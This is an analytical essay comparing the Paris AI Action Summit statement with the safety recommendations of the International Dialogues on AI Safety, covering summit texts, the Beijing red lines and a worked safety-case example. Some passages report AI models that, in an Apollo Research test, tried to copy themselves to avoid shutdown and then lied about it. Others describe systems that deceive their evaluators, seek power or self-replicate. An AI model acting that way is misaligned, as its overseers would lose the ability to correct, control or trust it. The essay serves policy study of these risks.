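# The Paris AI Action Summit declaration compared with the recommendations of scientists' AI safety dialogues

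## The AI summits and the scientist dialogues up to 2024

Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in New Delhi (February 2026). The British government called the first summit to discuss the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. At that summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that such models could do catastrophic harm. In Paris, about sixty governments endorsed a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris statement), which hardly mentions risk.

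Between October 2023 and September 2024, senior AI scientists from China and the West met three times and each time issued a joint statement asking governments to act against extreme risks. Almost nothing they asked for is in the Paris statement. Perhaps the scientists never had much influence over what governments wrote, or perhaps they had some only while Britain, whose government shared their concern, was running the summits. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what a summit text is, who the scientists were, and what governments and companies had already promised by the end of 2024.

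### What a summit declaration binds

Unlike a treaty, a summit declaration is not legally binding. No parliament ratifies it, no court applies it, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. The Bletchley Declaration uses verbs that fit this status: the governments "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve".

The texts still have some value. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), Velasco, Martinet and colleagues credit regular meetings with turning early talk into firmer promises, because a host could get companies at one summit to agree to bring something to the next. The memo dates from just before the Paris summit, and several of its authors also took part in the scientists' meetings, so they had a stake in the series going well.

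The same memo describes the summits as improvised, with no formal framework. The host chooses the theme and the guests. Its officials usually prepare a draft, other governments send back changes, and most of the bargaining is over before the delegations arrive, which is how governments could agree the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's opening day. Every signatory must accept every line, so negotiators tend to cut or make vague whatever an important government dislikes. The boldest ideas at Bletchley went into a chair's statement, which a host can publish on its own authority to report the discussion without committing anyone else.

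### The scientists' dialogues

In Track II diplomacy, experts from different countries hold unofficial talks in the hope that their conclusions will reach their governments. They may know officials well, but they speak in a personal capacity, as Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) explain in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such events. The precedent usually cited is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* links the conferences to several arms control treaties and to the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

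Guest and his co-authors thought that Chinese and American institutions may each hold back on safety because they expect the other side to do nothing, and that a public statement signed by experts from both countries could weaken that excuse. They also worried that officials would see the meetings as unauthorised meddling in foreign policy. They expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American ones, much as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash, and thought this might limit what the Chinese side could say. Those ties may also help the Chinese participants' views reach people in power more directly.

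The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, or "the dialogues") are talks of this kind. Four scientists convened them: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, now also at Tsinghua.

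They first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, and announced the result on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The timing was clearly deliberate, since one declared purpose, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), was to "inform intergovernmental processes".

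The second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, brought the scientists into their closest contact with the Chinese state. Their partner was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation funded by the central government and the city. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing laureate, joined the group. On the first day the participants agreed on a set of red lines, behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to show. On the second day they presented these to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is the organisers' own account and names none of the officials, so it is good evidence that the scientists had access to officials but rather poor evidence that the officials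 agreed with them.

In September 2024 the group met in Venice, in partnership with the Berggruen Institute, to work out how governments could enforce the red lines. This time policymakers, including former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined for the latter part. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) sets out the resulting proposals, which centre on emergency preparedness, safety assurance and research into verification.

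The Safe AI Forum has hosted the dialogues since the Beijing meeting. It was founded by Conor McGurk and Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the organisers' guide. It began as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, but people from such companies have signed the statements. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the forum's own account of the series, lists the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance as signatories in Beijing, and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic as a signatory in Venice. An official of Singapore's media and technology regulator also signed in Venice, so the dialogues were not wholly unofficial. Further meetings were held in Shanghai in 2025 and, according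 to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), in London in 2026.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In 2018, a House of Lords committee suggested a British summit on the ethical use of AI. The committee considered many of the hopes and fears about the technology unrealistic. By the time Rishi Sunak's government hosted about 150 people at Bletchley Park, extreme risk had become the main subject (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*).

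Much of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, would have fit in the Paris declaration, including its passages on health, education, bias, privacy, the digital divide and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The difference is in what the governments wrote about frontier AI. They agreed that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that systems do something other than what people intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. They believed the most significant capabilities of these models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

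"Issues of control" is a vague phrase that can cover both a chatbot ignoring an instruction and loss of control, where AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) does list loss of control among the most pressing potential harms that participants recognised, but it was a UK document that 27 other countries did not have to sign.

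The duties in the declaration were also light. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The declaration did not prohibit any capability. Still, Ritchie and colleagues count it as the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both China and the United States.

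On the second day, the countries at the summit agreed to support a scientific assessment of frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report ("the Report"). Britain supplied the secretariat and commissioned Bengio, one of the four conveners of the dialogues, to chair the Report. His brief was narrower than that of the dialogues. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the Report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

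A smaller group of leaders from ten countries and the European Union, without China, also met that day with the heads of AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants. They backed state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, partly through AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Britain announced its own institute at the summit.

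Participants also discussed several proposals that, according to the Chair's Summary, they agreed to revisit at the summits in South Korea and France. Several participants wanted to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. One suggested that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Others wanted governments to test models early in training.

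### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies, which vary widely in the strength of their wording.

Leaders met online on the first day of the Seoul summit and agreed the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government reprinted it with the other intergovernmental texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The signatories were the ten countries and the European Union that had met the companies at Bletchley. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", which already made safety one of three aims, and they did not repeat the warning of catastrophe. In an annex, they set out a shared ambition to build an international network to advance the science of AI safety.

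The Seoul Ministerial Statement, issued the next day, was more specific. In it, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it had the ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The Bletchley Declaration contains nothing as specific. The ministers also addressed thresholds, the points at which a model's risk would become severe without measures to reduce it.

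The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording was some way short of an agreement on shared limits. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

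China signed neither the Seoul Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement. Its absence from the Declaration means little, since China was not part of the small group in the leaders' session. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is more significant, because Chinese representatives came to Seoul in person and took part in that day's discussions on safety. Of the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, only China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign the Ministerial Statement. The UK government gave no reason and said that it looked forward to continued engagement with China.

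The Chinese company Zhipu AI was one of 16 developers that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the other fifteen. Nine were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), and the rest were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, at what level it would consider severe risks intolerable, and how it would keep them below that level. If no safeguard could do so, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

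On paper, the commitments went further than anything governments had asked of themselves. But they were voluntary, and each company would set its own threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Bengio welcomed the commitments in the same press release and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

| Text | Date | Signed or agreed by | China |
|---|---|---|---|
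| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) | Yes |
| Agreement to support the Report | 2 November 2023 | 29 countries and the EU | Yes |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | No |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | One company |
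| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No |

### What was due in Paris

By the summer of 2024, the French hosts had inherited a list of unfinished work. Bengio's group had published an interim version of the Report in time for the Seoul summit, and ministers looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. The 16 companies were due to deliver their safety frameworks by the same date. Each group knew it was responsible for its own documents.

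The governments' own plans were less certain to be carried out. They aimed to produce proposals, before they met in France, on thresholds for severe risks and the capabilities that would cross them. The Ministerial Statement names no body to write these proposals and no procedure for adopting them. Ideas left over from Bletchley, such as making companies' promises legally binding and requiring proof of safety before deployment, had even weaker backing. A British chair's summary said only that participants would discuss them again. France would largely decide whether any of these subjects were discussed in Paris.

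## What the scientists had asked governments to do

In three statements, signed near Oxford, in Beijing and in Venice, the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety listed more work that still needed to be done than the governments did. Near Oxford they concentrated on what each country should require of AI developers. In Beijing they listed things no AI system should do, and in Venice they focused on enforcement and emergencies.

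### From Oxford to Venice

The nineteen signatories of the Oxford statement believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories feared that terrorists might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control altogether.

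Most of their requests were for domestic regulation. Anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain level of capability would have to register it, even if it was a copy or modified version of an open-source model. The signatories argued that governments cannot see emerging risks if they do not know which models exist. Independent auditors would check how safe each frontier model was and how well its developer protected it from theft. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how a system would behave in outside tests and after release. If those predictions failed, the developer would have shown that it did not understand the system. Governments would monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.

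The Oxford signatories also wanted governments to define red lines. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and again before release, that the model would not cross a red line. The Chinese version is slightly stricter because developers "must" prove this to obtain the regulator's approval, which closely resembles a licence. Russell drew the same conclusion in the press release, saying that companies unable to demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

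The Oxford statement did not name any red lines. The participants in Beijing agreed on five, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people have expressly agreed to this and help it do so. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
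- **Power seeking.** No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
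- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines.

Enforcing the other four red lines depends on the red line against deception, since a model that can fool its examiners could pass every other test. The red line against power seeking is probably the hardest of the five to enforce. A tester can check before release whether a model can copy itself, but someone has to judge whether a gain in influence is "undue", and the behaviour may appear only once the model is in use.

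Experts disagree about whether red lines would work. Participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discussed red lines for AI systems that do AI research by themselves, which are similar to the first red line on the Beijing list. One thought that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it relates to the danger it is meant to prevent. An employee of a leading AI company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and another participant worried that lines drawn too early would hold back useful work. These difficulties are serious for anyone writing a law but matter less for a summit statement, in which governments could accept the principle and leave the definitions for later.

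The Beijing participants also proposed that each country adopt rules in line with a global standard. To make countries comply, an international audit would check those rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The participants proposed extending registration to training runs above a certain amount of computing power, so that a government would know about a powerful model before it was finished. They also wanted multilateral institutions that could enforce the red lines and ensure that the benefits of AI were "shared broadly".

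In Venice the group proposed three processes in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024), the first of which was emergency preparedness. Each state would give an authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would jointly draw up a global contingency plan. An international body would bring them together and make sure that every member had a minimum set of measures: registration, disclosure and "tripwires". The signatories did not define tripwires, but several of them had already described something similar in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). That paper proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Governments could then agree on the rules without first agreeing on how fast AI will develop.

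The second process was a safety assurance framework, under which developers would have to prove that their most capable models were safe. The third was research into how a state could verify what a developer or another state claims about the safety of its AI. Possible methods include outside audits, software that records what was done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. These methods would have to protect confidential information, because neither an American company nor the Chinese government is likely to open its systems to a rival.

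The Venice signatories were also the only ones to comment on the summits. They praised the two that had taken place and asked states to fund their AI safety institutes properly and to keep holding summits.

Their request for money meanwhile became less precise. In Oxford and Beijing, the scientists asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and public funders to match that proportion. For comparison, Bengio and Hinton's paper estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of scientific publications on AI were about safety. The Venice statement instead proposed global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research. Noema, whose editor co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, printed a version of the statement that still had the one-third target. Somebody seems to have softened the target, though neither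 version gives a reason.

Futurism complained that the Venice statement was "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might arise. The scientists referred to the Beijing red lines, which are fairly specific, but did not explain why a system might start to cross them. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers train a system by rewarding it, and the reward rarely captures everything they want, so the system may learn to pursue the literal target instead. A capable enough system might then win people's trust, acquire money or copy itself to other servers to stop anyone from interfering. They present this as a danger of future systems.

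### A worked example: the model that passes a threshold

The safety assurance framework combines red lines, audits and the developer's burden of proof in one procedure. A test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that it is absent, since users may bring it out later with better prompts or extra software. The Venice signatories therefore wanted early-warning thresholds, set at a level of capability where a model may be close to a red line.

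Developers in both the West and China have since written down similar ideas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan for an "alert threshold", which shows that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next round of tests. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

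Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be very good at biology. The relevant red line is substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. Regulators have set the early-warning threshold lower, at the point where a model can find faults in laboratory procedures for handling viruses as well as a specialist can. The company's previous model was well below that threshold and needed only limited testing. The new one does better than the specialists. It may not have crossed the red line, because making a weapon takes more than good advice, but nobody can say with confidence how close it is.

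The company would now have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch one based on the Beijing red lines. It has four parts:

1. **Scope.** The developer says which system the case covers and how people will use it. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account has access, and an AI assistant reports suspicious activity to staff. The developer leaves a margin for the improvements that users might achieve in a year with better prompts and tools. Once the model has exceeded that margin, the developer needs a new case.
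2. **Objective.** The yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million.
3. **Argument.** The sketch uses an "inability argument": the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. That would be hard to maintain for the biology model, so its developer would more likely argue that its safeguards work, for instance that the model refuses dangerous requests and that staff catch users who get round the refusals.
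4. **Evidence.** The developer supplies test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts of how its abilities might grow.

Independent auditors would then check the company's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. Under the Venice proposals, a state could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would test whether the assumptions in the safety case still held, and shut the model down if someone used it in a setting the case did not cover.

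Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the objective of a yearly risk as low as one in ten million. Showing this from experience, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. (With no events in *n* independent years, the upper limit on the yearly risk is roughly 3/*n*.) The figure would have to come from an understanding of how the system can fail. Safety cases have a long record in other industries. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), but engineers understand a reactor far better than anyone understands a large AI model.

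Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only as an illustration and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. They also report that critics of safety cases in other industries think the cases create a false sense of security. Most practitioners believe safety cases work, they write, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they do.

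The Venice signatories nevertheless wanted a quantitative analysis good enough to convince "the scientific community". Taken literally, this would keep some models off the market until scientists could produce such an analysis. Russell was happy to accept that, but a government competing for AI investment would find it hard to. Bengio and colleagues reasonably answer that the burden on developers grows with the danger of the model. A developer can easily show that a weak model is safe, so governments that doubt AI will become very powerful should expect their companies to have little trouble meeting the requirement.

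### Twelve requests, and what a summit could do about them

The three statements overlap a good deal, so the table combines their requests into twelve. It separates the requests that governments can fully meet in a summit text from those they can only begin to meet there.

| Request | Where the scientists made it | What a summit text could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledge catastrophic risk and loss of control | All three | Grant it in a sentence |
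| 2. Register powerful models | All three | Support the aim; registration needs domestic law |
| 3. Require independent audits of developers | Oxford, Venice | Support the aim; audits need domestic law |
| 4. Set red lines, with shutdown of systems that cross them | Oxford (shutdown), Beijing (the five lines), Venice (enforcement) | Name the lines; compulsory shutdown needs domestic law |
| 5. Make developers prove that their systems are safe | All three | Support the principle; the duty needs domestic law |
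| 6. Report incidents and prepare contingency plans | Oxford (tracking incidents), Venice (both) | Start joint planning; compulsory reporting needs domestic law |
| 7. Create an international coordinating body | All three, in different forms | Start the process; strong powers would need a treaty |
| 8. Tie market access to safety standards | Beijing, Venice | Support the aim; it needs domestic law and probably trade agreements |
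| 9. Spend a large share of AI research money on safety | Oxford and Beijing (one third), Venice ("a significant fraction") | Set a target; the money needs budgets and company decisions |
| 10. Fund research into verification | Venice | Announce a programme; the money needs budgets |
| 11. Fund safety institutes and continue the summits | Venice; Oxford also wanted a global network of institutions | Promise both; the money needs budgets |
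| 12. Share the benefits of AI broadly | Beijing; Oxford in passing | Adopt it as a goal in a sentence |

The first item, acknowledging catastrophic risk, is more a premise of all three statements than a request. None of them explicitly asks governments to do it, but a government that does not accept the risk has little reason to act on most of the other items.

A fair test of items 2 to 5 and 8 is whether governments in Paris supported the aim or agreed to work on it. The statement can't fairly be faulted for failing to register models or shut them down, because several of the countries would have needed their parliaments to pass a law first. Governments had agreed to work on such an aim in Seoul, where ministers planned joint work on thresholds for severe risks without creating any legal duties. They have less of an excuse on items 1, 11 and 12, which required only that they agree on the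 wording and, for the institutes, find some money later.

When the scientists met again in London in April 2026, they asked for "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to set thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. The text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They also conceded that nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The Oxford demand to shut down every copy is probably unenforceable for such models, even with a law.

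### Whom the signatories represented

Nobody elected the people who wrote this list, which is an obvious objection to judging a summit by it. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names 47 people who signed at least one of the three statements, and only eleven who signed all of them. Five of the 47 work for FAR.AI or the Safe AI Forum, the organisations that ran the meetings. Apart from a few listed without a post, nearly all have positions in China, North America, Britain or Singapore. None has a post at an institution in Africa, Latin America, India or France, although one works for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris.

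The group was also selected by opinion, since most people who accept an invitation to discuss extreme risks from AI, and then sign a statement about them, already believe in those risks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has long dismissed fears of human extinction, is not on the list. The list does include the heads of AI companies, so Noema was too generous in calling the group "disinterested scientists". The scientists did not claim to speak for their whole field. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their joint paper that there was "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

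One reply is that the statements, which were never meant to survey opinion, are valuable because prominent people on both sides of a rivalry could agree on the same text. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that talks between governments cannot escape politics, whereas scientists have often helped rival countries cooperate because they concentrate on evidence. Some signatories also had something to lose. The chief executive of a Chinese AI developer, for example, signed a request for rules that would bind his own company.

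People outside the group also support the scientists' warning and, to a lesser extent, their remedies. The governments at Bletchley accepted that catastrophic harm was possible. The International AI Safety Report, which also covers loss of control, involves a much broader group than the dialogues. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. The report is not entirely independent of the dialogues, because Bengio chairs it.

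Of the proposed remedies, red lines have gained the most visible support. In *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, Jackson (2025) reported that more than 200 scientists and politicians called for binding global limits in September 2025. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that the appeal now has over 300 prominent signatories and the support of more than 90 organisations. These people also chose to sign, and their examples of what to prohibit, such as mass surveillance, go beyond the Beijing list. The proposals to spend a third of research budgets on safety and to close markets to countries with weak rules have no comparable support. A government could reject both and still take the scientists' warning seriously, but the support for red lines makes it hard to dismiss that warning as the concern of only 47 people.

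## How France changed the agenda and drafted the statement

France had dropped "safety" from the summit's name by May 2024, when ministers in Seoul called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". That was more than three months before the scientists in Venice asked states to keep the summits going. By July, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), France had "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control to promote its own vision of AI governance. That month Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, called for "concrete action" in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024). Donald Trump did not win the American election until November, so his government can hardly have caused the change.

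### From safety to action

The Paris programme had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Public interest AI meant projects that companies have little reason to fund, such as datasets in languages most developers neglect. Safety was part of the trust theme. Nobody could attend every session because they ran at the same time.

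The event was also much larger than its predecessors. About 30 governments took part in Seoul, while France invited some 90 countries and nearly 1,000 politicians, executives, researchers, campaigners and artists. In January 2025, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues published *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They expected the wider agenda to bring in emerging AI powers such as India, but saw a danger that it would dilute the work on safety, which they still described as a core part of the summit.

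Bouverot gave several reasons for the change. Tech Policy Press quoted her as saying on a podcast that "safety" tends to focus on the risks and so hold people back. She also thought that AI companies had already made plenty of commitments, and that Paris should make these compatible with one another and with existing regulation before anyone asked for new ones.

Another reason was participation. A background text of 7 February, carried by IEU Monitoring (2025), described AI as a subject for governments, researchers, businesses, artists and civil society to work on together. India co-chaired the summit, which made it harder to dismiss as a club of rich countries. But neither India nor France was likely to press for strict controls on developers. In March 2024 the Indian government had told companies to get its permission before releasing certain models, then quickly backed down when the industry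 objected. France had lobbied for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act.

France also wanted investment. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) described the event as partly an attempt to make Europe a leader in AI again, and noted that on the eve of the summit Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI infrastructure in France. An introduction to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called the future of AI a question of sovereignty. Macron told the delegates that the summit expressed France's belief in progress, according to the transcript published by Vie publique, a French government website. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, concluded that "action" in the new name meant getting people to adopt AI.

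Before the summit, Stuart Russell, a convener of the dialogues, thought France was signalling to companies that it would not burden them with obligations. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, would certainly have welcomed that, since it had lobbied on the AI Act alongside the government. Critics quoted in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, by the blogger Zvi, point out that Mistral co-founder Cédric O used to work with Macron, and they suspect the company shaped the summit. They show a connection and a common interest, but not that Mistral had any say over the agenda.

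### The "science fiction" remark

In an interview published shortly before the summit, Bouverot used the phrases "science fiction" and "no evidence" about different things. Many of the summit's critics believe that she dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says that she did and that she saw "no evidence" for such risks.

She said "there was a bit of a science fiction moment" in late 2023, when ChatGPT and similar tools had caught the public's imagination and Britain held its summit. She thought the debate had since become more practical. The Paris agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system might escape human control, and she said of it, "There's no evidence of that risk today". Her first remark describes the mood of the time and is milder than Transformer's paraphrase, but the second flatly rejects one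 of the scientists' main concerns.

Bouverot's claim was also too strong. Two months earlier, the testing organisation Apollo Research had given several leading models a scenario in which they were about to be shut down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and some lied when the researchers asked why. The scenario was fictional and the attempts failed, so the experiment did not show that a system could escape. But ministers in Seoul had already warned of both behaviours, and Bouverot could have called the experiment weak evidence. She also said she wanted to work from the existing level of scientific consensus, and scientists disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

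She returned to the phrase at the opening ceremony on 10 February, saying it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", as reported in Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). This time it was evidently a slogan, because banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took the opening address to mean that delegates could dismiss existential risk.

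Bouverot's opening speech did warn about the environment, calling AI's current trajectory unsustainable because of the energy and resources it consumes (Milmo, 2025, *‘Engine of inequality’*). In an article three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) listed "a loss of control" among concerns about AI, along with concentrations of power and the effects on jobs and the environment. The phrase is too brief to show whether she had changed her mind or was only listing other people's concerns.

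### The case for the French approach

Some researchers welcomed the change of subject. They had complained since Bletchley that talk of human extinction distracted from existing harms such as biased algorithms and disinformation. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who attended the British summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". A government could agree with her and still want strict international rules.

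France had considered such rules. In 2024 Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion co-chaired the national AI commission that published the report *AI: our ambition for France*, according to Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*. The commission proposed a World AI Organization to set binding standards and audits. The proposal was close to two of the scientists' requests, for independent audits and an international coordinating body, and went well beyond what governments had agreed at Bletchley.

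The idea would also have suited France's wish to spread the benefits of AI more widely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a similar agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would help countries gain access to AI and check that they were following safety rules. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to the most advanced chips. Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the summits and the network of AI safety institutes over many years, so a summit could have begun the process without a treaty.

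The summit's preparatory work on governance was much more cautious. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, explained that "governance" need not mean regulation and could include voluntary commitments, codes of conduct and open standards. The group listed safety among its principles but reached no conclusion on how to make different countries' standards and policies work together.

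It then compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, based on reports from the organisations running them. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check these reports. The group was therefore not close to being able to audit AI developers. It was also never likely to revive the commission's proposal, because it looked for points of consensus among more than fifty participants, including companies that an audit would have affected.

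### What the trust theme produced

Most of the practical work on safety took place outside the statement. In November 2024 the British AI Safety Institute and GovAI held a conference where companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments reported on their safety frameworks. Dennis and colleagues, whose institution co-hosted the conference, describe it as a "Road to France" event. Torchio notes that France also set up its own safety institute.

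In Paris, Britain signed separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability, according to a spokesman for the prime minister quoted in The Times's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*. The organisers also planned a foundation funded by governments, companies and philanthropists. According to Transformer, citing Politico, a leaked slide deck listed "trust and safety tooling" among the foundation's flagship projects. Such tools may be useful, but governments could not use them to determine when a model had become too dangerous to release.

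The companies' frameworks were due in Paris but were not on the official programme. According to RUSI, organisations that wanted to discuss them and new security threats hastily arranged their own events in hotels around the city. Leaving the frameworks out is hard to reconcile with Bouverot's view that Paris should consolidate existing commitments, because checking whether companies had kept their Seoul promises would have fitted that aim and needed no new pledge.

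### How the governments agreed the text

Diplomats normally negotiate summit statements in private, but the EU's procedures left a partial record of this one. The European Commission negotiated for the EU and needed the approval of the member states, acting through the Council of the European Union. The Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the Commission's steps up to 4 February. The table adds the end of the member states' vote, the date of the leaked draft, the change of government in Washington, the first report of American demands and the outcome of the summit.

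| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The Commission tells the Council that it intends to endorse the summit's statements |
| 2 December 2024 | The Council authorises the Commission to negotiate |
| 14 January 2025 | The Commission presents a draft to officials of the member states |
| 20 January | Trump takes office |
| 21 January | The Commission presents a draft again |
| 30 January | Date on the draft that later leaked |
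| 31 January | The Commission presents a draft for the third time |
| 4 February | The Commission submits the final version |
| 6 February | The member states complete their vote |
| 10 February | The summit opens; The Times reports the American demands |
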